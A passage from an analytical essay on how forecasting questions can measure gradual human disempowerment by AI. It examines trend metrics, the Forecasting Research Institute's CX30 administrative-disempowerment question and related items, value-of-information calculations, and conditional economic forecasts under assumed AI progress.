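One metric in the Pentagon study shows how odd the results can be. The share of leading American AI papers with Pentagon funding had been declining. The stakeholders expected it to keep falling, to 3.5% in 2023, while the crowd expected it to stay at about 5.6%. The stakeholders' forecast would score roughly zero because it followed the trend, even though it implied a loss of more than a third. The crowd's forecast of no change would score as an upward departure from the trend.

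Even an accelerating decline can go unnoticed. Suppose people make 90% of some kind of decision, and their share is falling by half a percentage point a year. The annual fall then grows by half a point each year, from 1 point in the first year to 5.5 points in the tenth. If analysts update the projection annually by extending the latest fall, it is wrong by only half a point each year. With an interval of 4 points, the trend departure is 0.125 every year. CSET classes anything below 0.3 as no departure, so none of the ten years would count as one, although the human share would have dropped from 90% to 57.5%.

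The table compares this with a steady fall of two points a year, using some alternative measures:

| Measure after ten years | Steady fall, 90% to 70% | Accelerating fall, 90% to 57.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Trend departure in the latest year | 0 | 0.125 |
| Sum of the ten annual trend departures | 0 | 1.25 |
| Gap from a projection made at the start and never updated | 0 | 27.5 points |
| Change from a fixed baseline | −20 points | −32.5 points |

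Only the fixed baseline shows the steady fall. It is the better choice when the amount of influence lost matters more than whether anyone predicted the loss, as it does for gradual disempowerment. Metaculus's labour forecasts already use a fixed baseline, giving employment as a change from 2025. A fixed baseline also suits metrics that are hard to recover once they pass a certain level, such as the number of officials who still know how to do a job without AI.

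The drawback of a fixed baseline is that almost everything moves away from it eventually, including metrics that rise or fall for harmless reasons. The base year matters too, and 2020 would be a bad choice for anything the pandemic disrupted. Adding up the annual departures avoids some of these problems by catching small changes in the same direction that would each go unnoticed, but it still misses a decline that never speeds up. A projection that nobody updates also reveals acceleration, but after ten years its interval may be so wide that almost any outcome falls inside it.

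Page and colleagues designed trend departure as a "surprise factor", a signal that an analyst should reconsider some assumption, so it makes sense for it to ignore a familiar trend. But each surprise makes the next one harder to detect. The interval for trade doubled from $71 billion for 2019 to $151 billion for 2020 because the 2020 projection included the 2019 drop. Measured against the earlier interval, the forecast for 2021 would have scored 2.0 instead of 0.9. If AI disrupted an occupation in several sharp steps, the later steps would score lower than the early ones even if they put as many people out of work.

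A question writer interested in slow change could therefore ask for one forecast and report it in two ways. The change since a fixed year would show how much people had lost, and the departure from trend would show whether the loss was speeding up. Both require past data, though. In the Pentagon study, a survey about government use of personal data had been run only once, so Page couldn't calculate a trend for it. Most of the measures that Kulveit and co-authors propose would need several years of new data before a projection meant much.

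### Twenty metrics with one cause

A cluster is less reliable when its metrics aren't independent. In 2020 the pandemic disrupted trade and restricted travel, so it could have lowered both US–China trade and the share of visas going to Chinese nationals without any rise in tension. Those two metrics had the highest scores in the tension cluster. The average of the other two is 0.25, less than half the published figure.

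Statisticians have a simple formula for how much independent information an average contains. If n metrics are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of r, then:

Effective number of metrics = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the metrics have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, four of them provide about as much information as 1.4 independent metrics, and twenty provide only as much as 1.6. The sixteen extra metrics would make the set look more thorough but add almost no information.

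This is a serious risk for a cluster about AI and work. A recession could reduce hiring, wages and hours together, and a fall in the price of AI could also affect all three. Adding metrics from culture and government would help, because a recession is less likely to change who writes songs or decides asylum claims. However, Kulveit and co-authors argue that losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, so some correlation between these areas would support their thesis, and decades of independent movement would count against it.

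Correlation also affects the weights. Tetlock asked how much more likely an event would be if one side of a debate were right than if the other were. Suppose two views start out equally plausible, and three events occur that are each twice as likely on the first view. If the events are independent, the odds for the first view become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If one cause produced all three, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. A question writer could also choose metrics by value of information, as McCaslin and colleagues did, but two questions that each rank highly may provide the same information.

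The weights also make the result easy to manipulate. Reasonable people could put the tension score at 0.4 or 0.8, so anyone who sets the weights after seeing the forecasts can choose the more convenient figure. Publishing the weights in advance would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop forecasters from shading their answers to promote a policy, a risk that Page and colleagues acknowledge. The scaling makes some metrics easier to manipulate than others, since lowering the trade forecast by $10 billion would add 0.14 to its score with the 2019 interval but only 0.06 with the 2021 one.

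Metaculus now publishes composites of this kind, which it calls indexes. Whoever creates an index gives each question a weight and decides whether a Yes moves the index up or down, as Metaculus explained when it launched the first one. For Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, people at a 2024 workshop imagined that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2030 and suggested questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They narrowed the list to eight questions. Metaculus invites readers to dispute the weights.

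By July 2026 Metaculus also had an AI Diffusion Index, which uses 21 questions to forecast how quickly society will adopt AI up to 2030. It comes closest to a cluster for gradual disempowerment, but it measures only the speed of adoption, so it is easy to decide whether an answer should raise or lower the index. In a disempowerment index, people would disagree about this for some questions, such as one about AI companions, and changing the weights would not settle the disagreement.

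## A threshold for administrative disempowerment: the Forecasting Research Institute's question

People will argue about how to weight the forecasts in an index. A question writer can avoid this by choosing one event that most people would recognise as a loss of influence and setting a threshold at which it counts. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with CX30, which comes from the same study as EX30, the question about autonomous purchasing. The question in CX30 is whether AI systems in some country will shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, or homes and jobs by 2030.

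### From an interview to five thresholds

McCaslin and colleagues ran the study from May 2022 to October 2023 and published it in August 2024. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named events that would change this probability, usually one for each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. McCaslin and colleagues call the resulting chain of events and probabilities a "conditional tree".

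A separate team wrote the resolution criteria, so interviewees didn't have to, and produced 75 questions. An interviewee would receive $1,000 if one of the most valuable questions came from their interview.

The expert behind CX30 imagined a "warning shot" in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important area of administration, for instance by blacklisting them. The harm would be significant and the response insufficient, perhaps a poor workaround or "security theater". This is a sudden version of what Kulveit and co-authors expect to happen gradually.

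The question writers turned the prompt into five thresholds. Any one of them, in any one country, is enough for a Yes:

| What AI systems restrict | Share affected | Duration | Real case given for scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial assets | At least 1% of people, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP | 1 year | British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20; Chinese banks froze over $5 billion for at least nine months in 2022 |
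| Voting, in a liberal democracy | At least 5% of voting-age citizens | One national election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of felony convictions |
| Movement | Over 3% of residents | 3 months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Internet access | Over 10% of the population | 3 months | None |
| Housing or employment | Over 5% of citizens | 1 year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

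Some thresholds are harder to reach than others. The voting threshold is twice the American figure, the housing threshold is 25 times the figure for the registry, and the movement threshold would require about 120 times as many people as are on the No Fly List. But 1% of Britain's population is about 670,000 people, so the 800,000 frozen accounts would have passed the threshold if each had belonged to a different person and stayed frozen for a year. The only remaining dispute would have been whether AI was responsible.

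The internet threshold may be the easiest to meet by accident, because it includes restrictions on "parts or functions" of the internet. If social media companies used face-scanning software to exclude everyone under 16, they could cut off more than 10% of the population in many countries. The criteria don't count access that was already illegal, so the answer might depend on whether a law or a company policy set the age limit.

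### What the criteria left out

The criteria leave out the expert's condition that the response is insufficient. If AI froze the accounts of 1% of a country's population for a year, the question would resolve Yes even if the government then dismantled the system, compensated everyone and outlawed anything similar. The same interviewee's prompt for 2050 also mentioned an insufficient response, and the resulting question, CX50, includes that condition. It requires AI to cause more than a million deaths that no human in control intended. A panel of experts must then find that the world's response over the next two years has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%.

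The omission makes a Yes to CX30 hard to interpret. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one, when a warning might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event, and suggested that administrative disempowerment might not provoke a useful reaction or might be especially hard to recover from. In the institute's earlier adversarial collaboration, people worried about AI had said they would become less worried after incidents that killed many people or did great damage, mostly for the reason the reader gave. If CX30 had kept the clause about the response, a Yes would have meant that the warning had failed.

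The criteria also require AI systems to be "responsible" for most of these restrictions but don't specify how much of the decision AI must make. They leave open whether a bank's software is responsible for freezes when employees approve nearly every one it recommends, though the SCHUFA ruling suggests that it is.

The question could also resolve Yes if AI takes over an exclusion that already exists. For example, a country that bars 6% of adults from voting because of criminal convictions might have its election office start using AI to compile the list, and the same people would be barred as before. Some people would call this a clerical change, while others would say that gradual disempowerment consists of such changes.

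When the institute put CX30 on public platforms, it added that "credible sources" must report the event but didn't name any. It also dropped a phrase that limited the asset threshold to AI systems deployed or contracted by someone inside the country. A foreign AI attack that froze a country's banks could therefore count on Manifold but not in the study. One Manifold commenter thought the criteria were far from what most people would understand by "administrative disempowerment", which to them suggested an AI taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail or force. The expert's prompt about blacklists is much closer to the criteria than to that interpretation, so the title may be more misleading than the thresholds.

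### Five unlikely events can make a likely question

Because any threshold is enough, their probabilities accumulate. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

A forecaster can consider each threshold unlikely and still give the question a 23% probability. A reader who took 23% as the probability that AI would keep 5% of citizens from voting would overestimate that risk more than fourfold.

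The thresholds probably aren't independent, since a government that used AI to restrict travel might also use it to restrict the internet. If they were always met together, the chance of a Yes would stay at 5%. Two people who agree on how likely each threshold is could therefore give very different forecasts because they disagree about how the thresholds are connected. Their forecasts alone wouldn't show the reason for the difference.

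The number of countries has a similar effect. If each of 190 countries had an independent 0.1% chance of passing some threshold, the chance that at least one would pass it would be 17%. CX30 also has no minimum population. In Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 residents, a three-month travel ban on a little over 300 people would meet the threshold. The study's question about robots doing physical work counts only countries with at least 20 million people, and a similar rule would have made CX30 a better measure of large-scale change.

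### The arithmetic of value of information

To find out which questions were worth asking, McCaslin and colleagues calculated what fraction of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each answer would be expected to remove. They asked for the probability of the event, c, the probability of extinction, U, and the probability of extinction if the event happens. The probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen follows from these. The calculation works out as:

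Share of uncertainty removed = [P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))] ÷ H(P(U))

where

D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

H(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a belief has moved from b to a. Someone who now believes a expects their logarithmic score to be better by D if they report a instead of their old forecast, b. H is the average improvement they would expect from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. The ratio is zero if the answer to a question wouldn't change the forecast, and 100% if it would settle whether extinction will happen.

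One of the eight superforecasters gave CX30 a 0.5% chance. This person put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, but said it would rise to 10% if CX30 happened. Since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, half of their probability of extinction came from the possibility of a Yes, and a No would reduce it to about 0.05%. The formula gives:

(0.005 × 0.3666 + 0.995 × 0.00015) ÷ 0.0079 = 25%

This matches the figure the study reports for this person. A forecaster who gave CX30 an 18% chance, and whose probability of extinction would only double from 0.1% to 0.2%, would get about 1.2%. A far less likely event can still be much more informative if it would change someone's mind enough.

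### How informative was CX30?

On average, CX30 removed 3.55% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, more than any other question that would resolve by 2030. The best of the ten popular questions from forecasting platforms, on whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. The study's 2030 questions were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' (p = .025).

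Most of CX30's score came from the one superforecaster with the 25% result. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Three of them wouldn't have changed their forecast of extinction if the question had resolved Yes, and one would have lowered it. Leaving out the 25% result would reduce the average for the study's seven 2030 questions by about a third.

McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because an unusual opinion in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason, but nobody can estimate the size of a faction from one member. The experts' results give CX30 some further support. The five who answered it also ranked it first among the 2030 questions, at 1.26%. An outlier raised this score too, but the others generally rated it well. The two groups' average extinction forecasts were very different, at 0.25% for the superforecasters and 17% for the experts.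 But the differences between individual questions weren't statistically significant in either group, so CX30's first place could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with forecasting platforms also favoured the study's questions. The superforecasters had already given quick forecasts on all 75, spending about a minute on each, and the researchers used these and other ratings to choose most of the questions for the full survey. They chose the platform questions by popularity. The nine-fold difference is therefore between questions that some of the same judges had helped to screen and questions that nobody had screened for how informative they were. It supports looking for informative questions, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from interviewing experts and how much from the screening.

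The forecasts were also unstable. Some superforecasters at first gave answers implying that extinction together with an event was more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible, and were asked to revise them. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two superforecasters raised their extinction forecasts about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Seven of the eight answered the follow-up survey, and the average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%.

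### Informative about extinction, not influence

CX30's score, like EX30's, measures information about human extinction, not about loss of influence, and this is its most important limit. For example, a hypothetical forecaster gives CX30 a 16% chance, the superforecasters' average, and thinks there is a 20% chance that most people will lose their influence over government by 2100. If CX30 happened, she would raise the second forecast to 50% but leave her forecast of extinction unchanged. By the same formula, learning whether CX30 happened would remove 9% of her uncertainty about the loss of influence and none about extinction.

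The ranking of another question, HS50, suggests that this problem arises in practice. HS50 asks whether, by 2050, rich Americans will give a much smaller share of their income or wealth to charity, corruption will become much worse in the US or EU, or autocracy will spread substantially. The experts ranked it last of the six longer-term questions they rated, and the superforecasters ranked it sixth of seven, though someone worried about a slow decline in human institutions might want to watch all three trends. On average, the experts thought extinction slightly less likely if HS50 resolved Yes.

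A researcher could repeat the exercise with loss of influence in place of extinction. Value of information depends only on what forecasters currently believe, so the question about the final outcome never has to resolve and could be worded more loosely than a forecasting platform would accept. But forecasters would still have to understand "influence" in roughly the same way. If one took it to mean the vote and another bargaining power at work, their scores would measure different things.

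### Prompts about slower change

Some of the study's other prompts are closer to gradual disempowerment than CX30. For HS30b, an expert imagined powerful AI systems "wrecking" important institutions such as democracies, while people responded inadequately or didn't seem to care. To resolve Yes by 2030, the question requires two things. First, a single AI system must do very well on a broad set of exam questions, explore the whole first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and earn at least $100 million or provide comparable value. Second, at least one of these must have happened:

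- At least two million more people have moved from democratic to autocratic rule than the other way.
- The share of Americans with friends or relatives they can count on has fallen by 15 percentage points since 2023.
- Trust in the police, the political system or the legal system has fallen by 30% since 2022 in the EU countries that belong to the OECD.
- The number of riots and attacks on civilians worldwide has doubled since 2022.
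- Experts judge that at least half of the past month's articles in the three most widely read online news sources contain misinformation or disinformation.

The criteria don't require AI to have caused the decline. If a coup ended democracy in a country the size of Slovenia, and an AI company had separately met the first condition, HS30b would resolve Yes. HS30b could also resolve No even if the change the expert had in mind occurred. For example, a group of specialised systems might take over a country's courts and ministries without any one of them being able to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Like CX30, HS30b omits the inadequate response.

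Joining the two conditions with "and" makes a Yes less likely, the reverse of what happens in CX30. If the conditions were independent and each had a 30% chance, a Yes would have a 9% chance. Requiring AI progress as well as social decline also prevents a recession or a war from triggering a Yes before AI is capable of much. But a claim that AI caused the decline needs evidence that AI contributed, such as elections in which AI systems spread false claims or courts that stopped hearing appeals against automated decisions.

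Question ZZ37 grew out of a worry about AI "enthralling" and directing tens of thousands of people, as a cult might. It resolves Yes if, by 2050, at least 2% of respondents in a representative American survey strongly agree that they rely on an AI's advice "for nearly every important decision" and that the AI they use most knows what is best for them. It can also resolve Yes based on a pair of survey questions about people's friends and relatives.

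This is much closer to measuring dependence than a count of AI users. But 2% of American adults is more than five million people, at least fifty times as many as the expert's tens of thousands. Fifty thousand people would be about 0.02% of American adults, so an ordinary survey of 1,000 would usually include none of them.

Sampling error alone could push a survey's result up to the 2% threshold. If the true share were 1.5%, a survey of 1,000 people would have about a one-in-eight chance of finding 2% or more. If ten organisations ran such surveys, the chance that at least one would find 2% or more would be nearly three in four. ZZ37 doesn't specify a survey or a sample size, so someone who wanted a Yes could keep looking until they found a survey that supported it. A better version would specify who runs the survey, how many people take part and what happens if several surveys disagree.

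Manifold's *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"* covers a similar kind of trust without using a survey. Its author plans to resolve it mostly on "vibes", and gives the example of whether people would overwhelmingly believe an AI system that contradicted Wikipedia. This avoids an arbitrary 2% threshold, but forecasters have to predict the author's opinion.

LR30, one of several prompts the question writers marked "not completed", combined worsening social lives, including the use of romantic chatbots, with declining democracy and trust in institutions. The writers had already found sources for friendship, democracy and trust when they wrote HS30b, so at least part of LR30 was measurable. LR30 was weak because it required only that the measures be falling and below their 2023 levels. A drop of a tenth of a percentage point would meet that requirement, and statistical noise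 could easily produce one.

Two other unfinished prompts concerned companies. In ZZ32, an AI system founds and successfully runs a major company with no humans involved, without any big breakthrough in alignment. In CG30a, an AI system substantially runs the most profitable company on the New York Stock Exchange, with unrestricted internet access and no rules about its alignment. Profits are easy to look up, but a company's official filings would list its human directors even if those directors approved whatever its software proposed.

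EX50, a completed question, relies on executives to identify such a change. It can resolve Yes in two ways, one of which requires at least three current or former senior executives of large American companies to say that AI performs 90% of what a human in some top role at their company did in 2022. EX50 is easier to resolve than the unfinished prompts, but, like EX30, it depends on what executives choose to say.

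### What a threshold does to slow change

A threshold turns a gradual process into a single event and discards everything below it. Here are two invented countries in which AI systems restrict people for long enough to meet CX30's conditions on duration:

| Share of people affected | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Financial assets | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Voting | 4.9% | 0% |
| Movement | 2.9% | 0% |
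| Internet access | 9.9% | 0% |
| Housing or employment | 4.9% | 0% |
| CX30's answer | No | Yes |

Assume that in Country A the frozen assets are worth less than 0.5% of GDP. Its citizens have lost more, but none of their losses count towards the question. The time limits can also leave out restrictions. If software barred 3% of residents from travelling for two months, then a different 3% for the next two months, and so on, it would affect 18% of the country in a year without reaching the threshold, because no one's ban would last three months.

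The levels were also chosen to make the questions informative, not to mark the point at which people lose control. The question writers adjusted a question's thresholds, or removed conditions, if a Yes or a No seemed too likely. This may be why the clause about the response disappeared. If CX30 had required AI to keep half of all citizens from voting, almost everyone would have expected a No, and getting one would have taught them little. With a threshold of 0.01%, a Yes might have been too likely. This approach makes sense if the aim is to learn from the answer, but it means that 5% is a level at which forecasters in 2023 were unsure, and a democracy could be in serious trouble well before reaching it.

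A warning based on such a threshold may come too late. Because a freeze must last a year, one that began in February 2029 couldn't produce a Yes before 2030. By then the people affected would have spent most of a year without their money, and the officials who used to handle such cases might have left.

Question writers can recover some of the lost detail by using several thresholds. For voting, they could ask separately whether AI systems will exclude at least 1%, 2% or 5% of citizens. If exclusion rose by half a percentage point a year, the answers would change after two, four and ten years instead of only once. A question about the highest percentage excluded in any country with at least five million people would keep even more information, if someone collected the data. Splitting CX30 into five questions would also show which restriction people expected, but each additional question needs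 forecasters.

The forecasts can also give a warning before any threshold is crossed. If a large, well-informed crowd raised its probability of a Yes from 8% to 40%, governments would have reason to investigate immediately, but CX30 hasn't had such a crowd.

### Sixteen forecasters

In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues invited the public to forecast CX30 on Metaculus, along with the extinction question, three other indicators and four conditional pairs that link extinction to each indicator. They also put versions on Manifold. These are the forecasts from the study and the two platforms:

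| Forecasters | Date | Probability of CX30 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the study | July 2023 | 16% | 8 |
| Experts in the study | 2023 | 37% | 5 |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 7.9% | 16 |
| Manifold | December 2025 | 34% | Apparently 5 |

Metaculus showed a wide range, from 3% to 23%. The two platforms' figures are also almost a year apart, so new events could explain some of the difference. With so few people, one or two confident traders on Manifold could equally explain it. For comparison, the median question on Metaculus's labour hub had 27 forecasters in October 2026, and those questions had been open for only about six months.

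Even fewer people have traded on the link between CX30 and extinction. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* put the probability of extinction at 34% if CX30 happened and 8% if it didn't, apparently based on trades by two people. McCaslin and colleagues had suspected that complex or technical questions would be less fun to forecast and attract fewer people. They warned that a question's high score for information may be of little use if forecasters don't engage with it.

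## Conditional questions: economic forecasts under assumed AI progress

The two Manifold forecasts of extinction are conditional, one on CX30 happening and the other on it not happening. Question writers can do the same for slower changes, for instance by asking how many Americans will be working in 2050 if AI reaches a given level by 2030. Since the question assumes that level of AI progress, any remaining disagreement is mostly about AI's effects.

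*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected conditional economic forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

Only about 3% of the invited experts finished the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers therefore gave more weight to experienced and North American economists. This lowered one of the main forecasts, the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050 after rapid AI progress, from 58% to 55%.

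### Three descriptions of 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load the dishwasher in some modern homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all software jobs that take up to five days and can draft a publishable novel. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

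An ability counts only if AI can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it, because laws or habits could delay its use for years.

Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would most often pick each description as the best match. The economists' averages were 39% for slow, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid. They then forecast economic outcomes with no assumption about AI and again under each scenario. These are their median forecasts for 2050:

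| Outcome | Recent level | No assumption | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Labour's share of output, non-farm business | 55.5% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
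| Median household income, 2023 dollars | $80,610 | $93,175 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In the rapid scenario, the typical household is 24% richer than in 2023, but workers receive a much smaller share of output and fewer adults work. Whether rapid progress seems good for people therefore depends on whether income or labour's share of output is used as a proxy for influence.

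The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2050 is 5% in the slow scenario and 6% in the rapid one. The difference is small because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. They do lower the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults working or looking for work.

AI experts expected larger changes after rapid progress, with growth of 5.3% and a labour share of 40%. But no group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers have discussed. Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to spread. Forecasters were also very uncertain. For example, the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that participation in 2050 would be 45.5% or lower after rapid progress.

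### Checking the answers against each other

Conditional forecasts have to fit together with unconditional ones. The rule is the law of total probability:

P(outcome) = P(condition) × P(outcome given condition) + P(no condition) × P(outcome given no condition)

Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance. They think participation has a 50% chance of falling below some level if progress is rapid and a 10% chance if it isn't. Their overall forecast has to be:

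0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 22%

If they say 35% instead, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. They may really think rapid progress has a 62.5% chance, or that the fall has a 93% chance if progress is rapid. Either change would make the answers consistent, but the two imply very different views of the future. If they say 60%, changing the probability of rapid progress cannot make the answers consistent, because the overall forecast must lie between 10% and 50%.

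The same rule applies to averages, but not exactly to the medians in the table. Weighting the economists' three participation forecasts by their scenario probabilities gives 57.6%, while their forecast without an assumption about AI progress was 58.3%. A gap that small could arise even if each economist's forecasts were consistent.

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on each person's answers. Some flagged probable typos, such as annual growth above 30%. Others flagged unusual patterns, such as a forecast that moved in the opposite direction from those of more than 85% of respondents. The researchers invited experts and superforecasters with flagged answers to reconsider, but told them they could keep any answer they meant.

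One check compared each person's overall forecast with the average implied by their scenario forecasts. As printed, it flags a gap between the two only if the gap is more than five times the overall forecast. That threshold may be a misprint, because someone who forecast 60% participation could fail only with a gap of more than 300 percentage points, which is impossible.

Only one check led the researchers to exclude forecasts. If a person's overall forecast lay outside the range of their three scenario forecasts and they didn't revise it, the researchers dropped their forecasts of that outcome for that year. This removed 6 of the 69 economists from the results for participation in 2030, and 133 of the 401 members of the public, who weren't asked to reconsider. The exclusions and revisions changed the medians very little, but they show how often people give conditional forecasts that contradict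 their overall view.

A forecaster can pass that check and still be too confident. Suppose someone expects overall growth of 2.5%, with a standard deviation of half a point, but also gives a 30% chance to a rapid scenario with growth of 4.5%. Growth in the other scenarios would then have to average about 1.6%. The gap between 4.5% and 1.6% alone creates a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so half a point is impossible. The survey's detailed results show this problem in about 6% to 16% of economists' answers, depending on the question, but its main text gives 11% to 21%.

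Inconsistent answers can be useful. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first gives an event a 10% chance, then thinks about a related development and arrives at 13%. For instance, the expert might give the development a 20% chance, and the event a 45% chance if the development happens and 5% if it doesn't. The change from 10% to 13% suggests that the first answer neglected something. Molly, who works at Metaculus, treats such a change as a sign that the related question is informative, and doesn't force the answers to agree.

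### Do people disagree about AI or about its effects?

Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote, concluded in 2025 that forecasters of AI's economic impact disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The survey points the other way. The researchers pooled the economists' forecasts and split the total variance into four parts. These are the results for participation in 2050:

| Source of variance | Share |
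|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.2% |

The forecasts explain why the last figure is so small. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between about 7% and 20%. Forecasts of participation are only about three points lower under rapid progress than under the other scenarios, so raising that probability from 7% to 20% lowers the overall forecast by about 0.4 points. By contrast, the middle half of participation forecasts within the rapid scenario ran from 50% to 60%.

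The calculation understates disagreement about AI progress because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. One economist may give the slow scenario a 17% chance and another 60%, and the calculation counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. Based on the median forecasts, that difference would be about one percentage point of participation, still much less than the five-point spread within the moderate scenario alone.

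The researchers acknowledge another limit: respondents may have imagined different things for the same scenario. Each scenario combines software with robots, and when respondents departed from the descriptions, they most often assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. An economist who pictured clumsy robots, for example, would expect care workers to keep their jobs.

Separating the two kinds of disagreement also keeps the forecasts useful for longer. In February 2026 a second panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the first panel's 10%, but forecast similar growth in 2030 if it happened (3.0%, compared with the first panel's 3.3%). The panels had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. A reader who now thinks rapid progress is much more likely can keep the conditional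 forecasts and change only the probability of each scenario. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would lower the overall forecast of participation in 2050 by about one percentage point.

For gradual disempowerment, this suggests that agreeing on how fast AI will improve would leave most of the argument unsettled. People may also disagree about which conditions to use. Someone who thinks the ownership of AI matters more than its abilities would find no scenario in this survey that isolated their concern. Molly suggests that people each break the problem into their own questions and then forecast one another's.

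### When the condition fails

If the condition of a forecasting question doesn't happen, the forecast is void and earns no score. Honesty is still the best policy, because the forecaster's report matters only in cases where the condition holds. But the reward for care shrinks with the chance of the condition. Under the Brier score, someone who believes p and reports q expects to lose:

P(condition) × (q − p)²

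Someone who believes 30% but carelessly reports 10% expects to lose 0.04 points on an ordinary question, but only 0.002 on a conditional question whose condition has a 5% chance of being met. Likewise, research that would earn an extra $100 in prize money on an ordinary question would earn an average of $5 on the conditional one. A platform could multiply the prize by twenty, but it would then pay large sums on the few questions whose conditions were met.

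Some conditions in the survey are even less likely. Respondents forecast growth and participation under six policies that the United States might adopt by the end of 2026. The median economist gave one of these, a federal job guarantee, a 0.8% chance. On a forecasting platform, a forecast that assumed this policy would be scored only if the policy were adopted, which at that probability would happen about once in 125 times. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by paying respondents for their time and for the best written reasoning, but nobody then had a financial reason to be accurate.

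Question writers can instead split a conditional question into two ordinary ones, "Will the condition happen?" and "Will the condition and the outcome both happen?" Both always resolve, and dividing the second probability by the first gives the conditional forecast. When the condition is unlikely, small errors in either probability cause large errors in the conditional forecast. If the condition has a 5% chance and both together have a 1.5% chance, the conditional forecast is 30%. If a forecaster rounds 1.5% up to 2%, the conditional forecast rises to 40%.

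Voiding questions whose conditions aren't met also slows learning. A forecaster who answers a hundred questions, each with a 5% chance of its condition being met, can expect about five scores, which is too few to show whether their judgement is good.

### A job guarantee that appears to cost jobs

A conditional forecast describes what the world will probably be like if the condition holds. It need not describe what the condition causes. Suppose a government will guarantee everyone a job only if AI causes a severe slump in employment, and that the guarantee would add two points to participation in any circumstances:

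| | Without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 60% | 62% |
| Severe slump | 52% | 54% |

Forecasters who know all this will predict participation of 54% if the government adopts the guarantee and 60% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who subtracts one from the other will conclude that the guarantee lowers participation by six points. The slump is a confounder, something that affects both the condition and the outcome.

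The same caution applies to AI progress. Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would leave the United States with roughly 10 million fewer jobs by 2050, based on a 4.2-point difference in labor force participation between the slow and rapid scenarios. They warn that this difference doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways. For example, a long economic boom might both pay for more AI research and draw people into work. The difference between the scenarios would then understate the number of people AI had displaced.

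Even if AI does lower the participation rate, it could do so in more than one way. Some respondents thought that rapid progress would make a universal basic income much more likely, and the median economist expected such a payment to reduce participation by two percentage points in 2030. People who leave work because the state pays them are in a different position from people whose employers replaced them, but both groups would lower the participation rate.

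An outcome that matches the rapid scenario doesn't show that progress was rapid, either. The economists forecast that labour's share would be 54% in 2030 after moderate progress and 52% after rapid progress, but inflation and customs duties can also lower the share.

For their policy questions, the researchers told respondents to judge each policy in isolation and ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. This instruction is right for estimating a policy's effect, but a platform couldn't score the answers fairly, because those circumstances would also affect the outcome. In the example, a forecaster who followed the instruction and assumed a one-in-five chance of a slump would predict about 60.4% participation with the guarantee, then lose points when the actual figure was 54%.

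### Markets that advise governments

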